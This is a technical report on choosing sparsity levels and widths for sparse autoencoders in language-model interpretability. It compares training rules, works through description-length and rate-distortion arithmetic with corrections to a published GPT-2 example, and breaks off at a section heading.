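# Choosing sparsity levels for sparse autoencoders in interpretability research

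## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its sparsity is set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a trained network computes by looking inside it. Anyone who trains an SAE must decide how many parts it may use at once to describe a state. Allowing several hundred parts instead of ten makes the description more accurate but longer. The choice also affects which parts the SAE finds.

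### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. The length of this list, d, depends on the model's design and is typically several hundred to several thousand.

Each number in an activation is the output of one "neuron". Trying to interpret an activation by working out what makes each number go up mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

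The usual explanation starts from the idea that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its d-dimensional activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the network has dimensions is called superposition.

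Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense (nearly always present), the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

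The pentagon shows why the features have to be rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also reads as 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two directions. A network can filter out this interference by setting negative readings to zero and subtracting a small constant from the rest, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that this also shrinks the true values. If two features that are not neighbours both have value 1, however, each reads 0.19 and the feature between them reads 0.62. No filter can correct this, because the activation is identical to one in which only the middle feature is present, with value 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful only if such coincidences are uncommon.

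How far the findings on superposition in toy networks apply to real language models is less settled than the field's vocabulary implies. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues still got polysemantic neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out. Superposition is still plausible, and it remains the working hypothesis behind SAEs.

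### Encoding and decoding

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the directions from many examples. An SAE does this with two equations. The first is the encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The second is the decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

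Each latent, or unit of the SAE's code, has one row of d weights in the encoder. The latent's pre-activation is the dot product of that row with x, plus a constant. The function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. Each latent also has a direction in the decoder, which is one column of W_dec. The approximation x̂ is the sum of the nonzero latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector b_dec.

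Three quantities describe the result:

- The width, D, is the number of latents in the dictionary.
- L0 is the number of latents that are nonzero per token, averaged over many tokens. A lower L0 means a sparser code.
- The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between x and x̂. Many papers divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average.

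Width is usually far larger than d. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with d = 512 and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports SAEs with up to 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations. The nominal width can overstate the number of working latents, because some die during training, meaning that they stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them.

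One latent from the 2023 work, for example, responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script in the same way. A latent may not match a feature that the network itself uses, so this report keeps the terms "latent" and "feature" distinct.

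Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In its general form the loss for one activation is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term is the squared error, S(z) is a penalty on codes with many or large nonzero values, and λ is a coefficient that the researcher picks. Something has to hold the number of active latents down. As L0 approaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial, since almost any d different directions can be combined to give any activation exactly. The dictionary then need not reflect anything about the network.

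### Four ways of setting L0

The methods in use differ mainly in σ and in the penalty. To compare them, we can use an SAE with five latents in five dimensions, whose directions are orthogonal and have length 1. (Directions in real dictionaries overlap, which complicates the calculation.) The best value for each latent is then its pre-activation, if that is positive. Token A gives the pre-activations 3.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8. Token B gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6.

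**The L1 penalty.** Bricken and colleagues used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) for σ, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. They made S(z) the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values. In the example, training minimises (a − z)² + λz for each latent, where a is its pre-activation. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, each latent falls by 0.5, or to zero if it was smaller than that, so token A's code becomes 2.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently developed SAEs for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

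The penalty removes weak latents, but it also makes the values of strong ones too small, a bias known as shrinkage. The penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction, because halving a latent's values and doubling the length of its direction halves that latent's penalty and leaves its contribution to the reconstruction the same. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every direction to length 1, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) did so by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

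This loss does not include L0, so the researcher chooses λ, trains the SAE, and then measures the resulting L0. The same λ can give very different L0 values depending on the model and the part of it being studied. In Anthropic's SAEs with 131,072 latents, λ = 5 gave an L0 of 39 for a one-layer model's MLP (the part of a layer that contains the neurons), 70 for a four-layer model's MLP, and 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream (the running total that the layers pass along). With λ = 2, the three values were 100, 264 and 82. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error by less than 1% and cut L0 by 30%.

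**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. The threshold determines whether a latent is on without changing how strongly it activates, so shrinkage disappears. The penalty is now λ times the number of nonzero latents, so λ still controls the average L0 only indirectly. In the example, keeping a latent with pre-activation a reduces the error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so the best threshold is the square root of λ. With λ = 1, the threshold is 1, token A keeps two latents, token B keeps none, and the average L0 is 1. With λ = 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.55 and the average L0 rises to 2.

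Training θ is difficult because a tiny change in the threshold usually switches no latent on or off, so the loss on a given token stays the same and training has no slope to follow. The average loss over all tokens does have a slope, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated this slope from the pre-activations within a narrow window around θ. In effect, training raises a threshold until dropping one more borderline activation would add λ to the error.

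A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so training needs no sparsity penalty. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule, and Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models. Its drawback is that every token gets k latents, however much or little there is to describe. With k = 2, the SAE keeps a pre-activation of 0.5 if it is among a token's two largest, but discards one of 0.6 on a token with two larger ones.

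**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) moved the limit from the token to the batch, the n tokens that the SAE processes together in one training step. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values in the batch. In the example, n × k is 4, so it keeps 3.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6, three of which belong to token A. On GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens every text, whose activation carries little information.

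Once the SAE was trained, Bussmann and colleagues replaced the BatchTopK rule with a single threshold for all latents, so that a token's code would not depend on the other tokens in its batch. They set the threshold by averaging, over many batches, the smallest value that the rule kept in each batch. A BatchTopK SAE in use is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold, and its average L0 may differ from k on new kinds of text.

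| Rule | Code for token A | Code for token B | Average L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 3.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| ReLU with L1, λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.17 |
| JumpReLU, λ = 1 | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.26 |
| JumpReLU, λ = 0.3 | 3.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
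| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |

All of these rules are still in use in 2026, though the L1 penalty has become less popular. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists the rules alongside newer proposals such as AdaptiveK, which uses the complexity of each input to predict how many latents it needs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) calls TopK a common architecture in recent work. *Follow the Features* (2026) still presents the L1 penalty as a frequent choice, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK and cites shrinkage as a fault of L1.

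Large public collections matter more than any of these statements, because many researchers download SAEs and never train one. *Llama Scope* (2024) used TopK. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 3 models, reports using JumpReLU throughout. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a collection trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Bussmann and colleagues had complained that reaching a particular L0 with JumpReLU took a compute-intensive search over λ. He and colleagues instead left λ at 1.0 and gave the training run a target L0 of either 80 or 160. They tested both targets at widths of 16,000 and 65,000, but they chose the targets beforehand, so their method makes it easier to reach a given L0 without showing which L0 to choose.

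### The sparsity-reconstruction plot

Most papers that propose a training method support it with a plot of reconstruction error against L0. For each method, the researchers train several SAEs of equal width at different sparsity levels and join the points into a curve. A lower curve means a smaller error for the same number of active latents.

In Anthropic's residual-stream SAEs, normalised error rose from 0.10 at an L0 of 82 to 0.16 at 33 and 0.25 at 9, which is a typical curve. Error is expected to rise as L0 falls, because a properly trained SAE that may use more latents can always do at least as well as one that may use fewer.

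The table above compares four rules at an average L0 of 2. JumpReLU and BatchTopK tie for the lowest error, 0.67. TopK has an error of 0.73 because it gives both tokens the same allowance, and L1 has an error of 1.17 because of shrinkage. Tests on language models show much the same order. Gao and colleagues found TopK better than ReLU with an L1 penalty at equal L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK on Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents. Bussmann and colleagues reported lower error for BatchTopK than for TopK or JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

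However, the ranking depends on how error is measured. Instead of comparing activations, one can measure how much worse the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. By that measure, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. He et al. likewise found that L0 had little effect on the share of variance their SAEs captured, but that a larger L0 generally improved the model's predictions.

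The plot of error against L0 does not show which point on the curve is best, because error falls as L0 rises and the curve has no minimum. Choosing a point requires deciding how much reduction in error justifies one more active latent. The coefficient λ sets this tradeoff, but researchers choose λ by hand. Anthropic's team wrote in 2024 that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, and that they chose the coefficient that gave the most useful features. The plot may also be unreliable for ranking methods, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show on synthetic data that an incorrect dictionary can score better on it than a correct one.

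### Why the sparsest code is a lookup table

If the SAE's width is fixed, one can avoid setting an exchange rate between error and L0 by choosing the largest acceptable error, ε, and taking the SAE with the lowest L0 that stays within it. If width can also vary, this rule leads to a useless SAE.

An SAE with N latents can reconstruct N stored activations exactly with an L0 of 1, provided no two activations point in the same direction. Latent j uses the j-th activation, scaled to length 1, as both its encoder row and its decoder direction. All biases are zero, and the SAE uses TopK with k = 1. For activation i, the pre-activation of latent j is the length of activation i times the cosine of the angle between activations i and j. This is largest when j = i, where the cosine is 1, so TopK keeps only latent i, whose value is the length of activation i. The decoder multiplies this length by the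 direction of activation i, which gives back the activation with zero error and so satisfies any ε. L0 could be lower only if the decoder's bias alone came within ε of the activation for some tokens. Allowing a larger error lets similar activations share a latent, so the SAE needs fewer latents but is still a lookup table.

We learn nothing from an SAE that stores each activation as its own latent. Its code for "Canada" only identifies one stored activation, with no part for "country" that would also appear in the code for "France". Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 (one active latent per input) reconstructs everything while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

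No one is close to building an SAE that works as a lookup table, with a latent for each activation. For Bricken and colleagues' 8 billion training activations, it would need up to 8 billion latents, 500 times the width of the GPT-4 SAE. Covering activations that the SAE has not yet seen would take far more. Bringing every possible activation of length 1 within a distance r of some latent's direction takes at least (1/r)^(d−1) latents, where d is the number of dimensions. For r = 0.5 and d = 512, that is 2^511. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results, one term depends only on k, and at k = 32 it leaves a normalised error of about 0.2 however wide the SAE becomes. This is an extrapolation from the widths they trained, so it is weak evidence about the true limit, but error evidently does not disappear at realistic sizes.

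Choosing the SAE with the "fewest active latents" still favours wider dictionaries at ordinary widths. Adding latents lowers the error at a given L0, so a wider dictionary can reach the same error with a lower L0. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing errors across widths for a related reason, which is that a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. Each active latent adds one to L0, but one picked from 16 million carries more information than one picked from 4,096.

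## Counting the bits needed to describe an activation

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way of compressing activations, and proposes counting the bits in its codes instead of the active latents. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, because halving 4,096 candidates twelve times leaves one. Naming one out of 16 million takes 24. By this measure, the better of two equally accurate SAEs is the one whose codes take fewer bits.

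### Sending activations in two parts

Suppose a sender holds the activations that a language model produced on a long text, and a receiver wants them with an error no larger than ε. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once. For each token, the sender then runs the encoder and transmits only the code z, which the receiver puts through the decoder to get x̂. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the code to a program's source code, and the decoder to the compiler that turns source code into something a computer can run. Information theorists call this a two-part code. Its description length is the total number of bits sent:

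description length = bits for the decoder + bits for the codes of all n tokens

Describing the decoder takes the same number of bits however long the text is, while the number of bits needed for the codes grows with n. Over enough text, the codes therefore account for almost all of the bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations.

The amount of text needed depends on the size of the dictionary. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the description of a public set of SAEs for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, lists 32 × 768 = 24,576 latents and 300 million training tokens. Each latent's direction has 768 numbers, so the decoder holds about 18.9 million numbers, or 151 million bits at 8 bits per number. That is about half a bit per token over the training text, but about 1,500 bits per token over a text of only 100,000 tokens, which is more than the codes themselves take in the example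 below.

Leaving the decoder out of the bit count is safe only if the dictionary does not grow with the text. A lookup table does grow, because it adds a latent with 768 numbers for every new activation. At 8 bits per number, its decoder takes 6,144 bits per token, as many as sending the activations without an SAE.

### The cost of one token's code

Most of the D values in a code are zero, so the sender only needs to list the active latents and their values. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) similarly describes SAEs as translating an activation into a short list of symbols.

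Each entry in the list has two parts. The latent's index takes log2 D bits, since D latents are available. Its value takes B bits, where B depends on how finely the sender rounds. Multiplying by the average number of active latents gives the bound that Ayonrinde and colleagues use:

description length per token ≲ L0 × (B + log2 D)

If the SAE has 4,096 latents, identifying one of them takes 12 bits. If it represents "Canada" with four latents and each value takes 7 bits, the code is 4 × (7 + 12) = 76 bits long.

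The sender has to round each active latent's value because an exact real number could take infinitely many bits. Seven bits allow 128 levels. If a latent's values run from 0 to 10, neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart, and rounding changes a value by at most 0.04. An active latent's value is always positive, so the sender doesn't need a bit for the sign.

The formula shows how much L0 must fall to offset an increase in width, which the sparsity-reconstruction plot does not. Doubling the width adds one bit to every index. For an SAE with 25,000 latents and 7-bit values, this raises the bits per active latent from 21.6 to 22.6, so doubling the width shortens the code only if it cuts L0 by more than 4.4%. An L0 of 65, for example, would have to fall to 62.

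*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) puts the same count to practical use outside interpretability, in systems that exchange activations instead of words. Its SAE has 4,096 latents, so each index takes 12 bits, and the indices of 16 active latents take 192 bits for each position in a message. The original 512 numbers take 16,384 bits at the usual 32 bits each.

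The formula omits the few extra bits needed when the number of active latents varies from token to token, as it does with L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The description must then also specify where each token's list of latents ends. Ten bits per token are enough to encode any length up to 1,023.

### Using how often each latent is active

The formula charges every latent the same price, but some latents are active far more often than others. A sender who knows this can give common events short names and rare events long ones, as Morse code does with letters. In the best possible scheme, an event with probability p costs log2(1/p) bits. The average cost is the entropy of the distribution:

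H = Σ p × log2(1/p)

To apply this to an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues round each latent's values and record how often each rounded value occurs, including zero. The entropy of that distribution is the average number of bits needed per token to describe the latent, and summing over all latents gives the description length of the whole code.

If a latent is zero on 98% of tokens, low on 1% and high on 1%, each zero takes log2(1/0.98), or 0.03 bits, to encode, and each low or high value takes 6.6 bits. The average is 0.16 bits per token. With 4,096 latents and one bit to distinguish low from high, the simpler formula would assign 13 bits to each nonzero value. These values occur on 2% of tokens, so the average would be 0.26 bits per token.

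The entropy always splits into the cost of saying whether a latent is active and the cost of saying how strongly. *BitSparse* (2026) gives this split for a related problem, storing the outputs of ReLU layers inside a neural network. If a share q of the entries is nonzero and each nonzero value takes B bits, the entropy per entry is

q log2(1/q) + (1 − q) log2(1/(1 − q)) + qB

where the first two terms are the cost of saying which entries are active. The formula treats all entries as independent and equally likely to be active. Any departure from this can only shorten the best code.

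For an SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the average probability q that a latent is active is 0.0026. Encoding that a latent is active then takes 8.6 bits, compared with 14.6 bits for listing its index. Encoding that all the other latents are inactive takes another 94 bits in total. Specifying which latents are active therefore takes 652 bits, compared with 950 for a list of 65 indices.

Most of this difference arises because a list has an order. The receiver adds up the latents' contributions, so listing "country" before "noun" gives the same x̂ as listing "noun" before "country", and the bits that encode the order are unnecessary. In the entropy calculation, every latent has a fixed position, so the total includes no bits for order.

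Unequal activation rates save more bits. Suppose 325 of the 25,000 latents are each active on 10% of tokens, which accounts for half of the L0 of 65, and the remaining latents split the other half equally. Identifying the active latents then takes about 510 bits. Two SAEs with the same width and L0 can therefore have quite different description lengths, and only the entropy version reflects the difference.

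### Why the code must be readable one latent at a time

An SAE should make activations easier to understand, as well as describe them in few bits. GPT-2's activations can be described in fewer bits without an SAE. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a sender could transmit the model once as the decoder, then identify each token of the text in 15.6 bits and let the receiver run the model to compute the activations exactly. This code is far shorter than any SAE's and has no error, but it explains nothing, because the decoder is the network that the researcher wanted to understand.

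Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by adding a requirement that they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code and z is made up of the separate latents' values z₁, z₂ and so on, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In words, a person can understand each latent alone, and the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their separate explanations. This sum is ordinary addition when the explanations are vectors, but closer to a list when they are verbal descriptions, such as "country" and "noun" for "Canada".

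The argument for the requirement is that people can hold only a few things in mind. An SAE with 25,000 latents has 312 million pairs, and many more combinations of three or four. If the meaning of the "country" latent depended on which other latents were active, a researcher who had studied it alone would still not know what it meant on the next token. The requirement would also help researchers who change one latent and observe the effect, because they could interpret the change without first interpreting all the other latents.

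A linear decoder meets the requirement at the level of vectors, because x̂ is a constant plus one contribution from each active latent. A decoder with several nonlinear layers might reconstruct activations from a shorter code, but it generally doesn't meet the requirement, because the contribution of one value could depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow latents that can be active only when a more general "parent" latent is active, since each such family can still be understood separately.

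Independent additivity also requires the description length of a code to be the sum of its latents' description lengths. If "country" and "North America" are often active together, a sender could use fewer bits by encoding one differently depending on whether the other is active. Adding up separate entropies ignores this dependence, so the sum is an upper limit on the bits the code needs, and the excess is larger when latents tend to be active together.

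Additivity of vectors, however, is a weak test of interpretability. The raw activation passes it, because it is the sum of its 768 neurons' values, each multiplied by that neuron's axis. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the raw activation a dense code that still satisfies independent additivity, but they also describe raw activations as entangled and uninterpretable. Both statements can be true only if the explanations have to add up as well as the vectors, and a linear decoder cannot guarantee that. It also cannot guarantee that changing two latents together has the sum of their separate effects on the model's output, because the layers after the SAE are nonlinear.

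A latent that mixes several features also passes the test. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, trained an SAE with a linear decoder and three latents, two of them active at a time, on synthetic data made from four concepts. The latents nearly matched single concepts at the start, but training turned them into mixtures because mixtures gave a lower error. A short, accurate and additive code can therefore have latents that do not correspond to anything in the data, and counting bits alone does not detect this.

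### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula by comparing three codes for GPT-2's activations. They use the layer 8 SAE from the public set described above, with an L0 of 65 and a width rounded to 25,000. With 7 bits per value, its code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token.

At the dense extreme, the sender uses no SAE and transmits the activation's 768 numbers at 7 bits each, which costs 5,376 bits.

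A one-hot code, in which exactly one latent is active, is the sparse extreme. GPT-2 computes a token's activation from that token and the text before it, and the SAEs were trained on sequences of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore assume one latent for every possible 128-token sequence, so D is 50,257^128. They give the code's length as 13,993 bits per token. By these figures, the SAE's code is about a quarter as long as the raw activation and a tenth as long as the one-hot code.

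The example was meant as an illustration, and the paper calls the comparison "slightly unfair" because only the SAE loses information. *Interpretability as Compression* lists the paper as a workshop contribution at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Several of the figures need correcting, and the corrections below are this report's arithmetic, except for the explanation of the one-hot figure, which comes from one of the paper's authors.

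In the one-hot code, the index of one latent among 50,257^128 takes 128 × 15.6 = 1,999 bits. A reader who had also calculated 1,999 asked in a forum discussion where 13,993 came from, and an author replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a value. But the formula adds the two, because the sender transmits one index and one value, so the total should be 1,999 + 7 = 2,006 bits. The author correctly pointed out that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405, but the correction makes the one-hot code 1.4 times as long as the SAE's instead of ten times.

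The size of the dictionary raises a harder problem. No one could build or send a decoder with 50,257^128 (about 10^602) latents, and its size could not be treated as negligible. If the dictionary instead holds only the activations from the 300 million training tokens, an index takes 28 bits and the whole code takes 35 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. The formula without the decoder would therefore rank this lookup table first, even though it is a poor compressor, because its decoder takes 6,144 bits per token and it fails on any text it has not stored.

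Ayonrinde and colleagues count 7 bits per value because an SAE's values are never negative. The numbers in a raw activation can also be negative, so they need 8 bits each at the same precision. The raw activation therefore takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits, rather than the 5,376 it would take at 7 bits each, which makes the SAE look better by comparison.

The SAE's figure is too high because it includes bits for the order in which the latents are listed. Sixty-five latents can be listed in 65! orders, all with the same meaning, so dropping the order saves log2(65!), or about 302 bits, and leaves about 1,103. The entropy formula with equal rates gives almost the same answer, 652 + 455 = 1,107 bits, where 455 bits encode the 65 values. Its answer is slightly higher because it lets the number of active latents vary.

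| Code for one token of GPT-2, layer 8 | Published bits | Corrected bits | Error besides rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, L0 = 65, D = 25,000 | 1,405 | about 1,103 | 7% of variance |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 6,144 | none |
| One-hot, all 128-token sequences, decoder not counted | 13,993 | 2,006 | none |

The SAE still has the shortest code in the table, but the last column shows that it is also the only one with a substantial error. It leaves 7% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Leaving out information can shorten any description, so the code lengths need to be compared again at equal error.

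### Comparing codes at the same error

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with exactly this problem. The distortion is the average error and the rate is the average number of bits sent. For an allowed distortion δ, the smallest possible rate is

R(δ) = min I(x; x̂), over all ways of producing x̂ with average error at most δ

Here I(x; x̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing x̂ reduces uncertainty about x. No code can do better than R(δ) on average, but codes that encode many items together can get arbitrarily close to it.

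Researchers who apply this theory to SAEs do not always measure the rate in bits. Mencattini and colleagues describe the same sender and receiver as Ayonrinde and colleagues but use L0 as the rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm. Both quantities are convenient in training, but neither counts the bits needed to specify an index, so neither can show when a wider dictionary requires too many bits.

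The formula for R(δ) is simple when x is a single number with a normal (Gaussian) distribution and variance σ²:

R(δ) = ½ log2(σ²/δ)

The sender needs one bit if the allowed squared error is a quarter of the variance, and two bits if it is a sixteenth. Each extra bit halves the typical error, which divides the squared error by four.

A good dense code with the same 7% error as the SAE needs ½ log2(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per number, or about 1,473 bits for all 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation. This is far below 6,144 bits and only 5% above the SAE's published figure of 1,405. Correcting for the order of the latents lowers the SAE's figure to 1,103 bits, which widens the gap again.

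Most of the apparent saving over the raw activation therefore came from tolerating error. Moving from 6,144 bits to 1,103 saves 5,041 bits. A dense code with no latents would save 4,671 of these by accepting an error of 7%, so only the remaining 370 bits could be due to sparsity.

These 370 bits matter because Ayonrinde and colleagues use the example to suggest that SAEs can compress activations because the underlying features are sparse. An SAE description shorter than the best dense code of equal accuracy would be evidence for this, since the dense code makes no use of sparse structure. Comparing the SAE with a precise copy of the activation doesn't test the claim, because a rough copy takes fewer bits than a precise one whether or not sparse features exist.

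It is uncertain whether the SAE beats a dense code, because 1,473 bits is an upper limit on what a dense code needs. For a given variance, a Gaussian distribution takes the most bits to describe, so activations with any other distribution would need fewer. The calculation also allows each of the 768 numbers the same relative error and ignores correlations between them. A sender can usually do better by rotating the activation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, then using more bits where the variance is largest. The optimal rule, water-filling, allows every direction the same absolute error and uses no bits for directions whose variance is smaller than that error.

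In a made-up case, 100 directions share 80% of the variance equally and the other 668 share the remaining 20%. At an overall error of 7%, water-filling needs 323 bits for the 100 large directions and 573 for the small ones, a total of 896 bits compared with the SAE's 1,103. Such a code would also satisfy independent additivity in the vector sense, because undoing a rotation is a linear operation.

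But 1,103 bits is also an upper limit, and comparing two upper limits can't establish which description actually needs fewer bits. If latents are active at unequal rates, the limit falls, by about 140 bits in the case described earlier. Seven bits per value is also much more precise than necessary when the reconstruction is already off by 7%. If a latent's active values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, rounding them to 3 bits adds an error of only 1/256, or 0.4%, of their average square. Using 3-bit values would shrink the SAE's code to roughly 840 bits and, if the directions overlap little, increase the error only slightly.

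A more careful method is to make the SAE's sender pay for its error. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this in a study of DINOv3, an image model whose activations also have 768 numbers. Their count for each activation has four terms:

- the cost of saying which k of G units are active, log2 of the number of possible sets, so that order costs nothing;
- the cost of the active units' values;
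- the cost of the residual x − x̂, described down to an allowed error δ;
- the dictionary's cost divided by the number of tokens that use it.

They use the Gaussian formula and water-filling to calculate the bits needed for the values and the residual. The count for every method includes the bits needed to describe its residual down to the same δ, so inaccuracy gives a dictionary no advantage. In the GPT-2 example, with 25,000 directions and 300 million tokens, the last term comes to about 0.9 bits per token, which supports leaving the decoder out of the count.

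For GPT-2, the SAE's residual has 7% of the activation's variance. If its distribution is otherwise similar to the activation's, each of its numbers would take 1.92 fewer bits to send at the precision of the raw activation, for a total of 4,671 bits. Adding 1,103 bits for the SAE's code gives 5,774, compared with 6,144 for sending the activation directly. The saving is again 370 bits, or 6%. With the published figure of 1,405 bits for the code, it would be about 70 bits, or 1%.

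Fel and colleagues used their count to compare an ordinary SAE with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. The directions in a block are active or inactive together, so one index identifies the whole block. At an allowed error of 20%, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than the ordinary SAE at every width and sparsity they tested. They caution that the minima are shallow and that the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact block size. The result shows that an ordinary SAE need not be the shortest additive code, even among codes with a sparse set of active units. The experiment used images, and it does not show that SAEs beat dense codes on text.

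The GPT-2 example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the published figures suggest. The SAE's code is much shorter than a precise copy of the activation, and shorter than a one-hot code that covers every possible text. If a dense code with the same 7% error needs the full 1,473 bits, the SAE's advantage over it is between 5% and 25%. That advantage could disappear if the variance of GPT-2's activations is concentrated in a few directions. Settling this would require measuring the variance of layer 8's activations in each direction and how often each latent takes each rounded value.

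## Choosing width and sparsity by the shortest description

Researchers can also choose an SAE by comparing codes at equal error. They fix the error, train SAEs of many widths that reach it, and keep the one whose codes take the fewest bits. This applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle from statistics, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data.

### The five steps

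Ayonrinde and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure:

1. Choose ε, the largest acceptable error. This can be the reconstruction error or the language model's prediction loss when x̂ replaces x.
2. Train SAEs with different combinations of width and L0 that stay within ε.
3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely, and stop at the coarsest rounding that keeps the error within ε.
4. Count how often each latent takes each rounded value, calculate each latent's entropy, and add up the entropies.
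5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

With a small dataset, the error in step 1 should be measured on examples the SAE has not seen, because a wide SAE can memorise its training data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues round every latent to the same precision. This wastes fewer bits than one might expect, because a latent that is only ever fully on or off takes just two values however fine the rounding is, so its entropy is at most one bit per token.

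The error tolerance ε has to be chosen separately, and Fel and colleagues did this by experiment in their study of the image model DINOv3. They rounded the model's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to simple classifiers trained for three tasks. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions barely got worse until the rounding had removed about 20% of the activations' variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to an error of about 10%. The tolerance therefore depends on the task, and Fel and colleagues compared their dictionaries at both levels.

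### When a wider dictionary saves bits

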